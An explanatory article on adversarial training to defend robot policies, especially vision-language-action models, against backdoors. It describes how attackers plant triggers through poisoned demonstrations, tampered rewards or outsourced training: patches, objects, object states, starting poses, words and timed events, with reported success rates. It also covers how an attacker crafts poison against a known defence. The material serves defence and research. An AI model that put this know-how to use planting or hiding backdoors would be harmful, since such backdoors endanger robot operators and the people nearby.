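# Adversarial training of robot policies against simulated backdoor triggers

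## How a robot policy comes to have a backdoor, and what adversarial training tries to do

A robot policy is the learned function that turns what a robot observes, and sometimes a written instruction, into its next action. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that stays hidden until a particular input condition, the trigger, appears. Adversarial training teaches a model to give the correct output on inputs altered to make it fail. Researchers developed it largely to protect image classifiers from tiny malicious changes to a picture. To use it against backdoors before deploying the robot, a defender makes simulated triggers, adds them to the training inputs, and trains the policy to continue its task when they appear.

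Suppose a robot arm sorts small parts from a tray, putting metal ones in the left bin and plastic ones in the right. It does this well for months, but whenever a green tape measure is in the camera's view, it puts metal parts in the right bin. Someone planted this behavior on purpose, and nobody at the factory knows about it. This example is invented, but researchers have demonstrated similar backdoors in the lab. *TMT* (2026), which studies how to detect such backdoors while the robot runs, used an eggplant as the trigger on a physical arm. With the eggplant in the scene and the instruction unchanged, the arm ignored the object it had been told to pick up, grasped a knife and moved it toward the middle of the workspace.

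### How the arm learns its job

One way to teach the arm is behaviour cloning: people steer it through the task many times, and the policy learns to imitate them. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey of the field, write the training loss as

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, l)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$, $o_{\le t}$ is everything the robot has observed up to time $t$, $l$ is the instruction, and $a_t$ is the action the human demonstrator took. The average is over the demonstrations in the dataset. The loss is small when the policy gives high probability to the demonstrated actions, so minimising it makes the policy imitate whatever the dataset contains, including any bad demonstrations.

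The other way is reinforcement learning. The arm tries actions and receives a numerical reward (say, one point for each part in the right bin), and training adjusts the policy to raise its expected total reward. The policy learns from this reward instead of from a demonstrator's correct actions, so anyone who can tamper with the reward can change what the policy learns.

Many recent manipulation robots run on a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. A visual encoder turns the images into numerical features, a language model combines those features with the instruction, and an action decoder produces the movement, often as seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for rotation, and one for the gripper. Developers first train the encoder and language model on web data, then fine-tune the whole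 model on robot demonstrations. OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters that most attack and defence studies use, was trained on about 970,000 demonstration episodes from a collection that 21 institutions contributed to. Few users could check that many episodes by watching them or afford to repeat the training.

### How the backdoor gets in

An attacker can plant a backdoor through the training data. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, assumed an attacker who publishes a dataset containing some malicious demonstrations and has no other access to the victim's model or training. Their trigger was a box with a toxic-material label, and the attacker's goal was for the robot to pick up the box and put it on the right side of the table. In LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks, the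 vision-language-action model π0 completed this goal in 97.0% of triggered trials on average, and OpenVLA in 58.4%. Malicious demonstrations made up a tenth of the training data in the main experiments, which is a lot for an attacker to slip into a large shared collection.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor during reinforcement learning by altering the agent's observations and rewards. The attacker still wants the agent to learn the real task well, because a near-optimal policy gives what *SleeperNets* (2024) calls the illusion of proper training. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) reports 100% attack success in several environments with little loss of task performance, even with rewards confined to their normal range. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) demonstrated this kind of attack on a real TurtleBot3,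 a small wheeled robot, using printed triggers.

A second way a policy can get a backdoor is through outsourced training. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described this for image classifiers. A user sends a network design and training data to a provider, gets trained parameters back, and accepts them if accuracy on a private held-out set reaches a target. A dishonest provider can meet that target and still return a network that classifies a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when it has a sticker on it. *BadVLA* (2025) applies the scenario to robots. With a red mug as the trigger, backdoored OpenVLA models succeeded in 95% to 100% of LIBERO trials without the mug. With the mug in view, their success rate was zero on three of the four task suites and 5% on the other.

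The user may also download a finished model and adapt it, but fine-tuning on clean data does not always remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored classifier of US street signs on Swedish signs, and it still did 25% worse on average when the trigger was present. For VLA models the results conflict. *BadVLA* reports attack success averaging above 90% after further fine-tuning on other tasks. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) planted the same backdoor in a base model and measured only 31.7% attack success after fine-tuning on clean data. Their own backdoor, designed to survive fine-tuning, still had a success rate of 95.3% in LIBERO and 79.8% on a real arm. So clean fine-tuning sometimes helps a great deal, but a user who does not know how the backdoor was planted cannot count on it. The attacker also does not need to take part in training. *Beyond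 Training-time Poisoning* (2025) covers backdoors that an attacker adds to an already trained reinforcement-learning policy by changing its weights.

Ordinary testing misses all of these backdoors because it only estimates how well the policy does under the conditions tested. A thousand trial picks without the tape measure don't show how the policy behaves when it is present, and another 10,000 wouldn't either. In *TrustVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a poisoned OpenVLA model that succeeded in 97.8% of clean episodes and 0% of triggered ones. A backdoored model can even score higher on clean tasks than one without the backdoor. In the physical-object study, OpenVLA's clean success on one task suite was 88.4% without the backdoor and 92.9% with it, so a buyer comparing the two on clean tasks would have picked the poisoned model.

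### The training objective

Adversarial training replaces the usual average loss with an average of worst cases. In the notation that Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, use for image classifiers, with the sum written as an average, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{x'\in B(x_i)}\ \mathrm{loss}\big(f_\theta(x'),\,y_i\big)$$

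The model $f_\theta$ has parameters $\theta$. Each of the $n$ training examples pairs an input $x_i$ with its correct output $y_i$. $B(x_i)$ is the set of altered versions of $x_i$ that the defender allows, and $x'$ is one of them. The loss measures how far the model's output on $x'$ is from $y_i$.

For the sorting arm, $x_i$ is a camera frame and $y_i$ is the action the demonstrator took at that moment. $B(x_i)$ could be every version of the frame in which a patch of a certain size covers some part of the picture. (The word "correct" is a little generous. As Zhou and colleagues point out, many trajectories can complete the same task, so the demonstrated one stands in for the truth.)

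The inner maximisation holds the parameters fixed and searches $B(x_i)$ for the alteration that makes the model fail worst. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) did this with projected gradient descent, which starts from a random allowed alteration, then repeatedly changes the input a little in the direction that raises the loss and moves it back inside the allowed set if it has left. On a frame showing a metal part, the search might find a patch that changes the arm's predicted movement from the left bin to the right.

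The outer step, the minimisation, adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss on the altered frame with its original label, "left bin". The search then starts again on the updated model, because the old patch may no longer be the worst one. A classical theorem justifies updating at the worst case found, though only for smooth functions and exact maximisers. Neural networks do not meet those conditions, but Mądry and colleagues report that the loss still fell steadily.

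A small final loss for every $x'$ in $B(x_i)$ guarantees that no allowed alteration fools the model on that example. In practice the search is only approximate, so the defender gets a weaker assurance, and the objective contains no term for alterations outside $B$. Mądry and colleagues' handwritten-digit classifier kept its accuracy for alterations up to the size used in training, but lost it abruptly at slightly larger sizes. Adversarial training also reduced accuracy on unaltered inputs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, their adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, against 95.2% for a network trained normally. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 45.8% under their hardest attack.

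The formula fits robots less well than it fits classifiers. A classifier processes each image separately, but each of the arm's movements changes what its camera sees next, and small errors accumulate over hundreds of steps. A physical trigger also stays in view and can disturb every step. Reinforcement learning has no $y_i$, so the defender needs a substitute, such as the reward or the actions of a policy known to be sound.

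### A weakness nobody planted, and one that somebody did

Mądry and colleagues were defending against adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that cause an honestly trained model to make mistakes. Gu and colleagues call these "bugs in non-malicious models". An attacker using adversarial examples looks for an accidental weakness left by training, while an attacker using a backdoor creates the weakness, during training or afterwards, and chooses its trigger.

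A planted trigger usually works across many inputs, whereas many adversarial examples are fitted to a single image. The tape measure, for instance, misdirects the arm whichever metal part is on the tray. But researchers have also found universal perturbations, which are single alterations that cause errors on many different inputs, even in models nobody has tampered with. A backdoor differs from these because someone planted the weakness in the model.

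*AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows that difference in tests of both kinds of attack on three VLA models in LIBERO. One adversarial patch method made OpenVLA fail in 100% of trials, SpatialVLA in about 55% and π0-fast in about 25%. The red-mug backdoor from *BadVLA* caused failure in roughly 98% of trials on all three. Adversarial patches exploit accidental weaknesses, which depend on the model's design, whereas an attacker can plant a backdoor in any model whose training they can influence.

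The inner search in adversarial training looks for the alteration that raises the loss most, which may not resemble the planted trigger. Defenders hope that a policy trained to ignore a broad enough set of alterations will also ignore the real trigger. It therefore matters which triggers the defender simulates (a patch, an object, a starting pose, a phrase) and whether a single alteration must work on many frames at once, as a real trigger does.

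### Two defenders

Some defenders train the policy themselves, on data that may be poisoned. The plant's engineers might have downloaded a public set of demonstrations and be about to train the sorting arm on it. They control the whole training process, and the backdoor does not exist yet, but the labels may be wrong. If some frames with the tape measure in view carry the label "right bin" for a metal part, then the attacker has chosen the $y_i$ in the objective, and adversarial training on those frames trains the policy to keep giving the wrong answer. Gao and colleagues study this situation in image classifiers, where the defender needs no separate clean data and does not have to sort poisoned examples from clean ones.

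Other defenders receive a finished model. The plant has bought the arm with its policy installed, or downloaded a checkpoint, and can record a modest number of clean runs on its own bench. Fu and colleagues describe a user who can inspect the model's internal activations and collect a few clean episodes in the target environment, but who has no poisoned data or triggered examples and doesn't know where the trigger is or how large it is. Their defence leaves the model's weights unchanged, whereas a defender who wants to use adversarial training must also be able to update them. The plant can trust the labels in this case because it recorded them itself, but the backdoor is already in the weights, and the small dataset limits how well the plant can remove it without damaging the skills the policy needs.

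### Two measures

Clean performance is the policy's accuracy, reward or task success with no trigger present. Attack success rate is the share of triggered trials in which the attacker's intended behaviour or failure occurs. Suppose the engineers run the sorting arm 200 times without the tape measure and it sorts correctly 190 times, so its clean performance is 95%. They then run it 200 times with a metal part on the tray and the tape measure in view. The arm puts the part in the right-hand bin 180 times, drops it 12 times and sorts correctly 8 times. The attack success rate is 90% (180 out of 200) if the attacker wanted the part in the right-hand bin, or 96% (192 out of 200) if the attacker wanted any failure.

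The choice of what to count can matter far more than that. In the physical-object study, on the LIBERO suite of pick-and-place tasks, backdoored OpenVLA failed its assigned task in 99.5% of triggered trials but completed the attacker's goal in only 63.1%. In most of the remaining trials, it moved toward the attacker's object but did not complete the goal.

Counting every failure also gives the attacker credit for the robot's ordinary clumsiness, a problem Li and colleagues raise in *AttackVLA*. On a real arm, their backdoored policy had a clean performance of just 60%. A trigger with no effect whatever would leave such a policy failing 40% of the time, and a plain failure count would report that as 40% attack success. (Their own figure for the arm, 50%, counts only trials in which it carried out the attacker's chosen sequence.) *BadVLA* corrects for this by comparing the suspect model with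 an honest baseline:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \min\left(1,\ \Big(1-\frac{S_{\text{trig}}}{\hat S_{\text{trig}}}\Big)\cdot\frac{S_{\text{clean}}}{\hat S_{\text{clean}}}\right)$$

$S$ is the suspect model's success rate with or without the trigger, and $\hat S$ is the baseline's. Suppose a baseline sorting arm with no backdoor succeeds 95% of the time without the tape measure and 94% with it. The backdoored arm succeeds 95% of the time without it and 4% with it, so it scores (1 − 4/94) × (95/95), or about 96%. The useless trigger on the clumsy robot scores zero if the baseline also succeeds 60% of the time.

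A defence has to do well on both measures. One defence tested in *AttackVLA* puts a protective sentence in front of every instruction, and it cut both the attacker's success and success on clean tasks to 0%. Since adversarial training is supposed to keep the robot working when a trigger appears, a good evaluation also reports task success with the trigger present. If the retrained sorting arm froze whenever it saw the tape measure, it would put no metal parts in the right-hand bin, so the targeted attack success rate would be zero, but it would also put none in the left-hand bin.

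## Choosing which triggers to simulate

The engineers who own the sorting arm must choose the set of altered inputs, $B$, before training. They don't know about the tape measure, so they start from the kinds of trigger that researchers have shown to work on robots. Li and colleagues, in their survey of VLA safety, group these triggers by where they enter the policy's input: words in the instruction, pixels in the image, physical objects in front of the camera, and the state of the robot itself. Other studies add triggers that unfold over time.

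*AttackVLA* comes closest to a direct comparison, because it tests patches, objects and words on the same three VLA models and the same LIBERO tasks. But the attacks it tests have different goals, and it defines success differently for each. BadVLA succeeds whenever the task fails, TabVLA succeeds if the arm stays still, and the paper's own attack, BackdoorVLA, succeeds only if the robot completes the attacker's sequence exactly. Evidence on the other trigger families comes from other models and robots. The published success rates show that every family can work, but they are a poor guide to which is most dangerous.

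### Patches and objects in the camera image

An image patch is a small block of pixels laid over the camera picture. In *AttackVLA*, BadVLA's patch made the three models fail in 98.75% to 100% of trials on average. Patches can be tiny. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) put a red square three pixels wide in the corner of a 96-by-96-pixel view from a simulated racing game. They added it to only 2.31% of the training frames, and the resulting policy accelerated on 96% of frames with the square, compared with 31% of frames with no patch. A square of fixed random noise, which is harder to spot, reached 80%.

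A simulator has to vary the patch's colour, texture, size and position, because the defender can't count on the attacker's patch being large or in a particular corner. *BadVLA* found that a patch covering 1% of the image was only moderately less effective on OpenVLA than one covering 10%, and that changing its position made almost no difference. Adding noise to every frame is no substitute for simulating patches, since average attack success in the same study was still 94.1% at the strongest noise level.

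In simulation, physical objects work about as well as pixel blocks as triggers. On OpenVLA, *BadVLA* reports average attack success of 98.3% for a pixel block, 97.8% for a red mug and 96.1% for a red stick. The attacker also has a wide choice of objects. *AttackVLA* reports that on one LIBERO suite, OpenVLA completed the attacker's whole sequence in at least 98.9% of trials with each of three triggers: a cup, a wine bottle and a popcorn container.

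Attack success rates drop on real hardware. TabVLA's visual trigger froze π0-fast in 94% of simulated trials but in only 20% of trials on a real Franka arm. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the real trigger was a blue cube instead of a red dot. A real object looks different under different lighting or from another angle, and the arm may hide part of it. The simulator therefore has to vary lighting, viewpoint and background as well as the object's identity, size and position. It also has to keep the object fixed in the scene. If the camera is mounted on the wrist, a mug pasted at the same pixels in every frame would appear to move with the gripper.

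### The state of an object or scene

A trigger can be the state of an otherwise harmless object. *FlowHijack* (An, Luo et al., 2026) used an upside-down cup as a trigger for the VLA model π0. On the LIBERO-Goal suite, the policy failed in every trial with the cup upside down, while its clean success rate stayed at 97.8%. With the same cup upright or on its side, it failed in only about 10% of trials. Moving the cup or scaling it to between half and double its original size made little difference.

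Upright cups don't activate this backdoor, so a simulator that only draws cups upright would leave the trigger out of training. For this family, the simulator has to keep the object the same and vary its state, such as inverted or upright, open or closed, full or empty. It should also vary parts of the scene that the task doesn't involve. An and colleagues also tested background triggers, such as a potted plant and a person wearing a watch, and failure rates ranged from about 67% to 100% across the four LIBERO suites.

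*ATAAT* (Chen, Long and colleagues, 2026) extends this family to spatial relations between objects. The paper presents an attack, although its full title refers to "adversarial tuning" against backdoor attacks. It reports a targeted success rate above 80% on OpenVLA with 5% of the training data poisoned.

### The robot's starting pose

Many policies also receive the robot's joint angles as input, and an attacker can use those as the trigger. In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used the starting pose of an SO-101, a low-cost arm with six joints. Their example of an attacker is a maintenance technician, who has a legitimate reason to reset the joints before a task. Across five policies and five real tasks, the trigger pose caused failure in 89.5% to 98.3% of trials, compared with 54.4% to 76.2% for their version of BadVLA, which relies on a visible object. The two attacks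 scored about the same in LIBERO. Guo and colleagues attribute the gap on the real arm to changes in how objects look, which don't affect joint angles.

Changing the camera image doesn't directly affect a trigger based on the arm's starting pose. When Guo and colleagues compressed the images to half quality, the attack still succeeded 86% of the time, and the policy's clean performance dropped sharply. To simulate this family of triggers, the defender has to vary the joint angles, individually and in combination, across the poses the arm could plausibly start from. The shifts can be small, since the attackers chose a pose that would look natural to someone nearby.

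### Words in the instruction

The evidence on text triggers conflicts. An and colleagues left them out because their preliminary studies, for which they give no figures, found that VLA models rely mainly on vision and are less sensitive to subtle changes in wording. *AttackVLA* measured the effect and found the opposite. Averaged over its three models, BackdoorVLA completed the attacker's sequence in 66.7% of trials with a trigger word alone, 46.2% with an object alone and 58.4% with both. The gap was largest for OpenVLA on LIBERO-Goal, where the attack succeeded in 100% of trials with the word and 5.3% with the object. In that suite, only the instruction changes between tasks while the scene stays the same, which may be why the policy relied so heavily on the words. The measured result deserves more weight, so a defender shouldn't skip text triggers on the assumption that VLA models rely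 mostly on vision.

The simulator has to vary the trigger words, their position in the sentence, and the phrasing around them. Rare words and odd punctuation are easy to generate, but ordinary words are harder to handle. TabVLA's trigger was "carefully", which an operator might well use in a genuine instruction. A policy trained to ignore every adverb would resist that trigger, but it would also ignore a reasonable request to take care.

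### Events over time

A trigger can also be an event. *StepTrigger* (Zhang, Obidov and Yang, 2026) simulated a four-legged robot that uses a vision-language model to choose its route. The trigger was the pattern of foot contacts from walking over a dense patch of small stones or spikes. After the trigger, the model chose to head for an object standing in for a person in 61 of 80 test cases (76%). It did so in only 6 of 80 cases where the robot had bumped into a wall, stopped abruptly or made some other rough contact. The tests covered single decisions, not full runs through the room.

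As with the upright cup, a defender who simulated only bumps and stumbles would miss the trigger, because the attackers had trained the model to treat those as harmless. The simulator needs to vary the terrain, the gait, and how long the contact lasts.

Timing matters for visible triggers too. In *TrojanWorld*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) attacked simulated agents that plan using a learned model of what will happen next. The trigger was a coloured sphere that appeared for a limited time, and the agents could keep taking the attacker's action after it disappeared. A defender therefore needs to vary when the trigger appears and for how long, and to train on the frames that follow it.

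Other event triggers include an opponent's sequence of moves in a competitive game (*Plan2Cleanse*, 2026) and the robot's own recent commands (*Silent Sabotage*, 2026). Retraining an agent against sequences is a separate problem, and so is handling triggers that need several conditions at once, such as the starting pose and image pattern in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026).

### Which families, how strong and how often

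Defenders can't simulate every possible trigger, but they can rule some out by checking what inputs the policy receives. If the sorting arm always receives the same built-in instruction, trigger words can't reach the policy. A policy that receives only the current camera frame, with no memory, can't recognise a sequence of events unless the sequence leaves a trace in that frame. The engineers can then ask who can change each remaining input. Anyone on the factory floor can leave an object on the bench, while only a few technicians can set the arm's starting pose.

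Some families are also easier to simulate faithfully than others. A patch takes a few lines of code, while an upside-down cup requires a 3D model or a new photograph, and a stony floor requires a physics simulation. Choosing triggers by convenience would be a mistake, because a policy trained only against patches gets no practice with triggers based on joint angles. Fu and colleagues, whose defence looks for compact visual triggers, say they can't guarantee that the robot will recover from image-wide filters or from triggers inseparable from the task's own objects. Those are also awkward to simulate, but leaving them out of training doesn't make attackers less likely to use them.

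The simulated triggers should vary in strength. If the engineers use only large, bright patches, the policy may learn to ignore only those. A useful upper limit is that a person looking at the altered frame should still be able to tell what the arm should do. If a patch covers the part on the tray, the picture no longer shows whether the part is metal or plastic, and training the policy to answer "left bin" anyway teaches it to guess.

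How often to add triggers partly depends on where in the task they fall. In the racing game, Kalra and colleagues limited themselves to 100 triggered frames per run. The red squares lowered the average reward from 833 to 795 when placed at random, and to about −4,700 when placed at moments when the policy was nearly certain that some action other than accelerating was right. The noise patch did much less damage, lowering the reward from 858 to 577. For the sorting arm, the moments that matter are probably the grasp and the turn toward a bin. A defender who picks frames uniformly will spend most of the training on stretches where a mistake does little harm, so it makes sense to pick more frames from the grasp and the turn.

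In the same study, Kalra and colleagues changed no action labels. They added the red square only to frames in which the demonstrator was already accelerating, and the policy learned to associate the square with the accelerator. A defender could create a similar association by accident when choosing which frames get a simulated trigger. If simulated mugs appear mostly in frames where the arm is heading for the right bin, the policy learns to associate mugs with that bin, even though every label is correct. To prevent this, each kind of trigger has to appear with every action about as often as that action occurs in the clean data.

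### Which action to train toward

The training target is normally the action that the demonstrator took in the original frame. Adding a mug at the edge of the bench doesn't change where a metal part belongs, so the right action stays the same. The dataset already contains that action, so using it takes little extra work.

Training the policy to return to the demonstrated action spares the defender from guessing what the attacker wants. In *TMT*, the attacker's goal varies even within a single LIBERO task, in which the arm must put two cans in a basket. One backdoor makes the arm move away from the cans, another makes it carry off a different object, and a third opens the gripper partway through. The demonstrated action is the right correction for all three.

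Training on the demonstrated action assumes that the trigger changes only what the policy perceives. The sphere in *TrojanWorld* meets this condition because the simulated robot can pass through it. A real toolbox would also obstruct the arm. If the engineers render one between the tray and the left bin, the demonstrated movement runs through it, and training on that movement would teach the arm to hit things.

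The engineers can have a motion planner find a path around the toolbox, or place a real toolbox on the bench and record a person doing the task. They can also throw out any frame in which the toolbox blocks the demonstrated path. This takes the least work, but it can link the toolbox to one direction of movement. A toolbox beside the left bin blocks only movements to the left, so after filtering it appears only in frames where the arm goes right. Kalra and colleagues used the same kind of association as an attack. It is safer to drop that toolbox position from the whole dataset.

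A fourth possibility is to label the blocked frames "stop". Stopping is correct if there is no safe way round, but "stop" is a poor general label for anything unfamiliar, since anyone could then halt the arm with an object such as a mug.

A changed starting pose requires new target actions even when nothing is in the way. Many policies output a change in position, so if the arm starts four centimetres further left and repeats the demonstrated movement, it ends up four centimetres off. A planner or a new demonstration has to supply a movement that corrects for the difference. A changed object state sometimes requires new actions too. An upside-down cup in the background doesn't, but if the task is to put a spoon in the cup, the new actions have to include turning it over first.

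Even when demonstration frames are perfectly labelled, most show the arm on a successful path, so they can miss the positions it reaches when a trigger pushes it off course. The trajectories in *BadVLA* start out normally after the trigger appears and then drift gradually. A policy that has partly resisted a trigger may end up a few centimetres off course, in a position no demonstrator visited. Engineers can cover those positions by running the policy in simulation with triggers present and having a planner or a person supply the correct action wherever the arm ends up.

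### A batch of 64 frames

Suppose the engineers choose three families of triggers to simulate: patches, physical objects and starting poses. They train on batches of 64 frames, half clean and half with a trigger. These numbers are invented for illustration.

The 32 clean frames come from the demonstrations. Of the 32 triggered frames, 12 have a patch, 12 have an object and 8 come from runs with an unusual starting pose. The patch and object frames are altered copies of 24 of the clean frames and keep their demonstrated actions, so "left bin" appears as often with a trigger as without one in those 24 pairs. The engineers recorded the 8 pose frames separately, sorting both metal and plastic parts from each new pose. All 64 frames are labeled with a correct action.

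As in behaviour cloning, the loss on one frame is $-\log p$, with $p$ the policy's probability for the correct action. Partway through training, the averages look like this:

| Frames | Number | Average loss | Matching probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 32 | 0.20 | 82% |
| Patch | 12 | 0.60 | 55% |
| Object | 12 | 1.00 | 37% |
| Starting pose | 8 | 0.30 | 74% |

The weighted loss for the batch is

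$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\bar L_{\text{clean}} + \lambda \sum_k w_k \bar L_k$$

Here $\bar L_{\text{clean}}$ is the average loss on the clean frames, $\bar L_k$ is the average for trigger family $k$, and $w_k$ is that family's share of the triggered half. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the triggered frames count overall. With 12, 12 and 8 frames out of 32, the shares are 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25, so the triggered part comes to

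$$0.375 \times 0.60 + 0.375 \times 1.00 + 0.25 \times 0.30 = 0.675$$

If every frame counts equally, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the batch loss is

$$L = 0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times 0.675 = 0.4375$$

The object frames make up 19% of the batch and 43% of this loss, while the clean frames make up half the batch and 23% of the loss. If the engineers worry that the arm is getting worse at ordinary sorting, they can lower $\lambda$ to 0.2. The loss becomes 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.675 = 0.295, and the clean frames now account for 54% of it. The total is smaller only because the hard frames count for less, not because the policy has improved.

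The total loss can also fall while the policy barely improves on one family of triggers. Suppose that after more training the average losses are 0.22 on clean frames, 0.25 on patches, 0.90 on objects and 0.25 on poses. With $\lambda$ back at 0.5, the batch loss has dropped from 0.44 to 0.36, but about four-fifths of that drop came from patches. With an object in view, the probability of the correct action has risen only from 37% to 41%. This matters because the tape measure is an object. The engineers should therefore track each family's loss separately. They could then raise the weight on objects, or check whether their simulated objects are hiding the part that the arm is supposed to sort.

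## Adding simulated attacks while the model is being trained

Every frame in that batch of 64 had a correct label. Engineers who train the sorting arm on downloaded demonstrations can't assume their labels are correct, because some frames may already pair the tape measure with the attacker's action. Nearly all the research on this problem concerns image classifiers, most of them trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes such as dogs, ships and trucks.

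### Attacking each batch before training on it

*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method called poison immunity. At every training step, the defender runs a small poisoning attack on the current batch of images, then trains the network to classify them correctly despite the attack. The method doesn't require clean data or a way to detect images poisoned by a real attacker.

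The method grew out of work on targeted poisoning, in which the attacker wants the network to misclassify one particular image. The attacker makes slight changes to some of the training images and leaves their labels alone. The attacker's problem is

$$\min_{x_p}\ \mathrm{loss}\big(f_{\theta(x_p)}(x_t),\,y_t\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta(x_p)=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i}\mathrm{loss}\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

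Here $x_p$ are the poisoned images, $x_t$ is the target image, and $y_t$ is the wrong label the attacker wants the network to give it. The parameters $\theta(x_p)$ are the result of training on a dataset that includes the poisoned images. The two optimisations are nested because the attacker can't judge a set of poisoned images without knowing what network they would produce. Backdoor attacks have the same structure, except that the target is any image with the trigger on it.

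The defender doesn't know the real target, so the method uses stand-ins from the training data. With 128 images per batch, as in the experiments, one training step goes like this:

1. Split the batch at random. Each image has a 75% chance of joining the poison group, so about 96 images end up there. The other 32 or so become surrogate targets.
2. Choose a wrong label for the targets. The defender takes the most common label in the poison group, say "dog", because attackers of this kind usually poison images from the class they want the target mistaken for.
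3. Attack the current network. The defender slightly alters the pixels of the poison group so that training on those images would push the network toward calling the targets dogs. To find the right pixels, the attack compares two gradients: the parameter change that the poison group would cause, and the change that would come from training on the targets with the label "dog". It adjusts the pixels to bring the two into line, which is why the attack goes by the name of gradient matching.
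4. Restore the labels. The targets get their own labels back in place of "dog", and the altered images keep the labels they had.
5. Update the network on all 128 images and move on to the next batch.

Step 4 uses the labels from the downloaded dataset, so the method depends on the correctly labelled examples outweighing any that an attacker has mislabelled.

Gradient matching normally takes 250 rounds of pixel adjustment, but Geiping and colleagues use 5, which they describe as a compromise between a strong attack and limited time. An attacker has to craft the poisoned images on a stand-in network, and the images may not work on the one the victim trains later. The defender has the actual network and only needs images that work on it at that moment. Even with 5 rounds, training took 4 hours and 14 minutes, against 16 minutes without the defence.

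The defender also has to decide in advance how large an alteration to defend against, because an attacker with no limit could replace the training images altogether. In the main experiments, each pixel could change by at most 16 levels on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. The method otherwise assumes a powerful attacker who knows the network's design, the training settings and the defence, but not the random choices made during training.

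Against gradient matching, the defence cut attack success from 90% to 0%, while accuracy fell from 92.0% to 88.3%. Each of these success rates comes from only 20 trials, so the true rate with the defence could still be up to about 14%. Training against gradient matching also protected the network from attacks that weren't simulated during training. In one of these, a backdoor attack, the attacker hides the effect of a trigger patch in faint changes to other images, so the patch never appears in the training data. The attack's success rate fell from 55.6% to 3.3%, compared with 24.8% when the defender simulated the backdoor attack itself.

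The proportion of each batch that the defender attacks makes a large difference. In a test that retrained only the network's last layer, a different targeted attack succeeded every time without the defence. It succeeded in 90% of trials when a quarter of each batch went into the poison group, in 70% with half, and in 10% with three-quarters. A filter for statistical outliers among the training images did better in this test, with 0% attack success and higher accuracy, but Geiping and colleagues had given it the expected number of poisoned images.

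A defence can look good because the attacker didn't know about it. Geiping and colleagues therefore looked for the best attack on their own method. They found that the attacker should train a private copy of the network with the same defence and settings, then craft the poisoned images on that copy. Their reported results use this attack wherever possible. When they also simulated the defence's pixel changes while crafting the poison, the attack got weaker.

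Some of the protection also remained after further training without the defence. When Geiping and colleagues trained a base network with poison immunity and then retrained its last layer on poisoned data, the attack succeeded in 20% of trials. This is encouraging for anyone who releases a base model for others to adapt, although fine-tuning a VLA model usually changes far more than one layer.

### Training against patches

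The tape measure resembles a patch more than a faint change to every pixel. Geiping and colleagues tested patches separately by adding a four-by-four-pixel trigger, either a random checkerboard or a Firefox logo, to 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images. They compared several ways of simulating patches during training, and the table gives the attack success rate for each.

| Patches simulated in training | Checkerboard trigger | Logo trigger |
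|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 79.7% |
| Random noise | 29.8% | 66.1% |
| Larger random noise | 33.9% | 54.5% |
| Noise optimised as an attack | 62.7% | 79.9% |
| Pieces of other training images | 25.8% | 25.6% |

Random noise protected the network fairly well against a noisy trigger but much less well against the logo. Pieces of other photographs worked about equally well against both, presumably because they contain a wider range of shapes and colours. For the sorting arm, this suggests pasting in pictures of real tools, cups and packaging instead of coloured squares.

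Adversarial training calls for training against the worst case, so in theory the optimised patches should have worked best. Training against them took six hours and barely helped. Geiping and colleagues suggest that their search may have used the wrong objective, or should have optimised the patch's position and shape as well as its contents. Training against patches from a poor search can work less well than training against a good random sample.

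Each image piece covered a quarter of the picture, so the method also mixed the two images' labels, a technique known as CutMix. Mixing labels doesn't always work for a robot policy. If the arm's action is a set of numbers, a mixture of "move left" and "move right" sends the part somewhere between the bins, so the engineers would have to keep the demonstrated action instead.

In a 2023 journal version of their study, Gao and colleagues found that CutMix weakened patch backdoors when the attacker's training images had correct labels, but gave far from satisfactory results when the attacker changed the labels.

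### Warping the image or changing its pixels

Gao and colleagues compared different kinds of image alteration under the standard adversarial-training objective. In pixel-bounded training, the search can slightly change the brightness of every pixel. In spatial training, it moves pixels, which slightly warps the picture.

Their first trigger was a three-by-three checkerboard, which they put on 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images. After ordinary training, the classifier was 94.82% accurate on clean images and the attack succeeded every time. Spatial training cut attack success to 3.03% but also lowered accuracy on clean images to 84.21%, which means about three times as many mistakes.

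Random warping takes much less computation because it needs no search. At nearly the same accuracy (83.68%), it left the attack with a 44.98% success rate. Stronger random warping reduced that rate to 9.89%, with accuracy at 80.49%, but increasing the strength further raised the attack's success rate and lowered accuracy. The search is therefore worth the extra computation here, unlike with the optimised patches, perhaps because a small warp can vary in far fewer ways than the contents of a patch.

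Pixel-bounded training did badly against the checkerboard. With changes of up to 12 brightness levels, accuracy dropped to about 80% and the attack still succeeded in every trial. Attack success did not come close to zero until 16 levels, where accuracy was about 70%.

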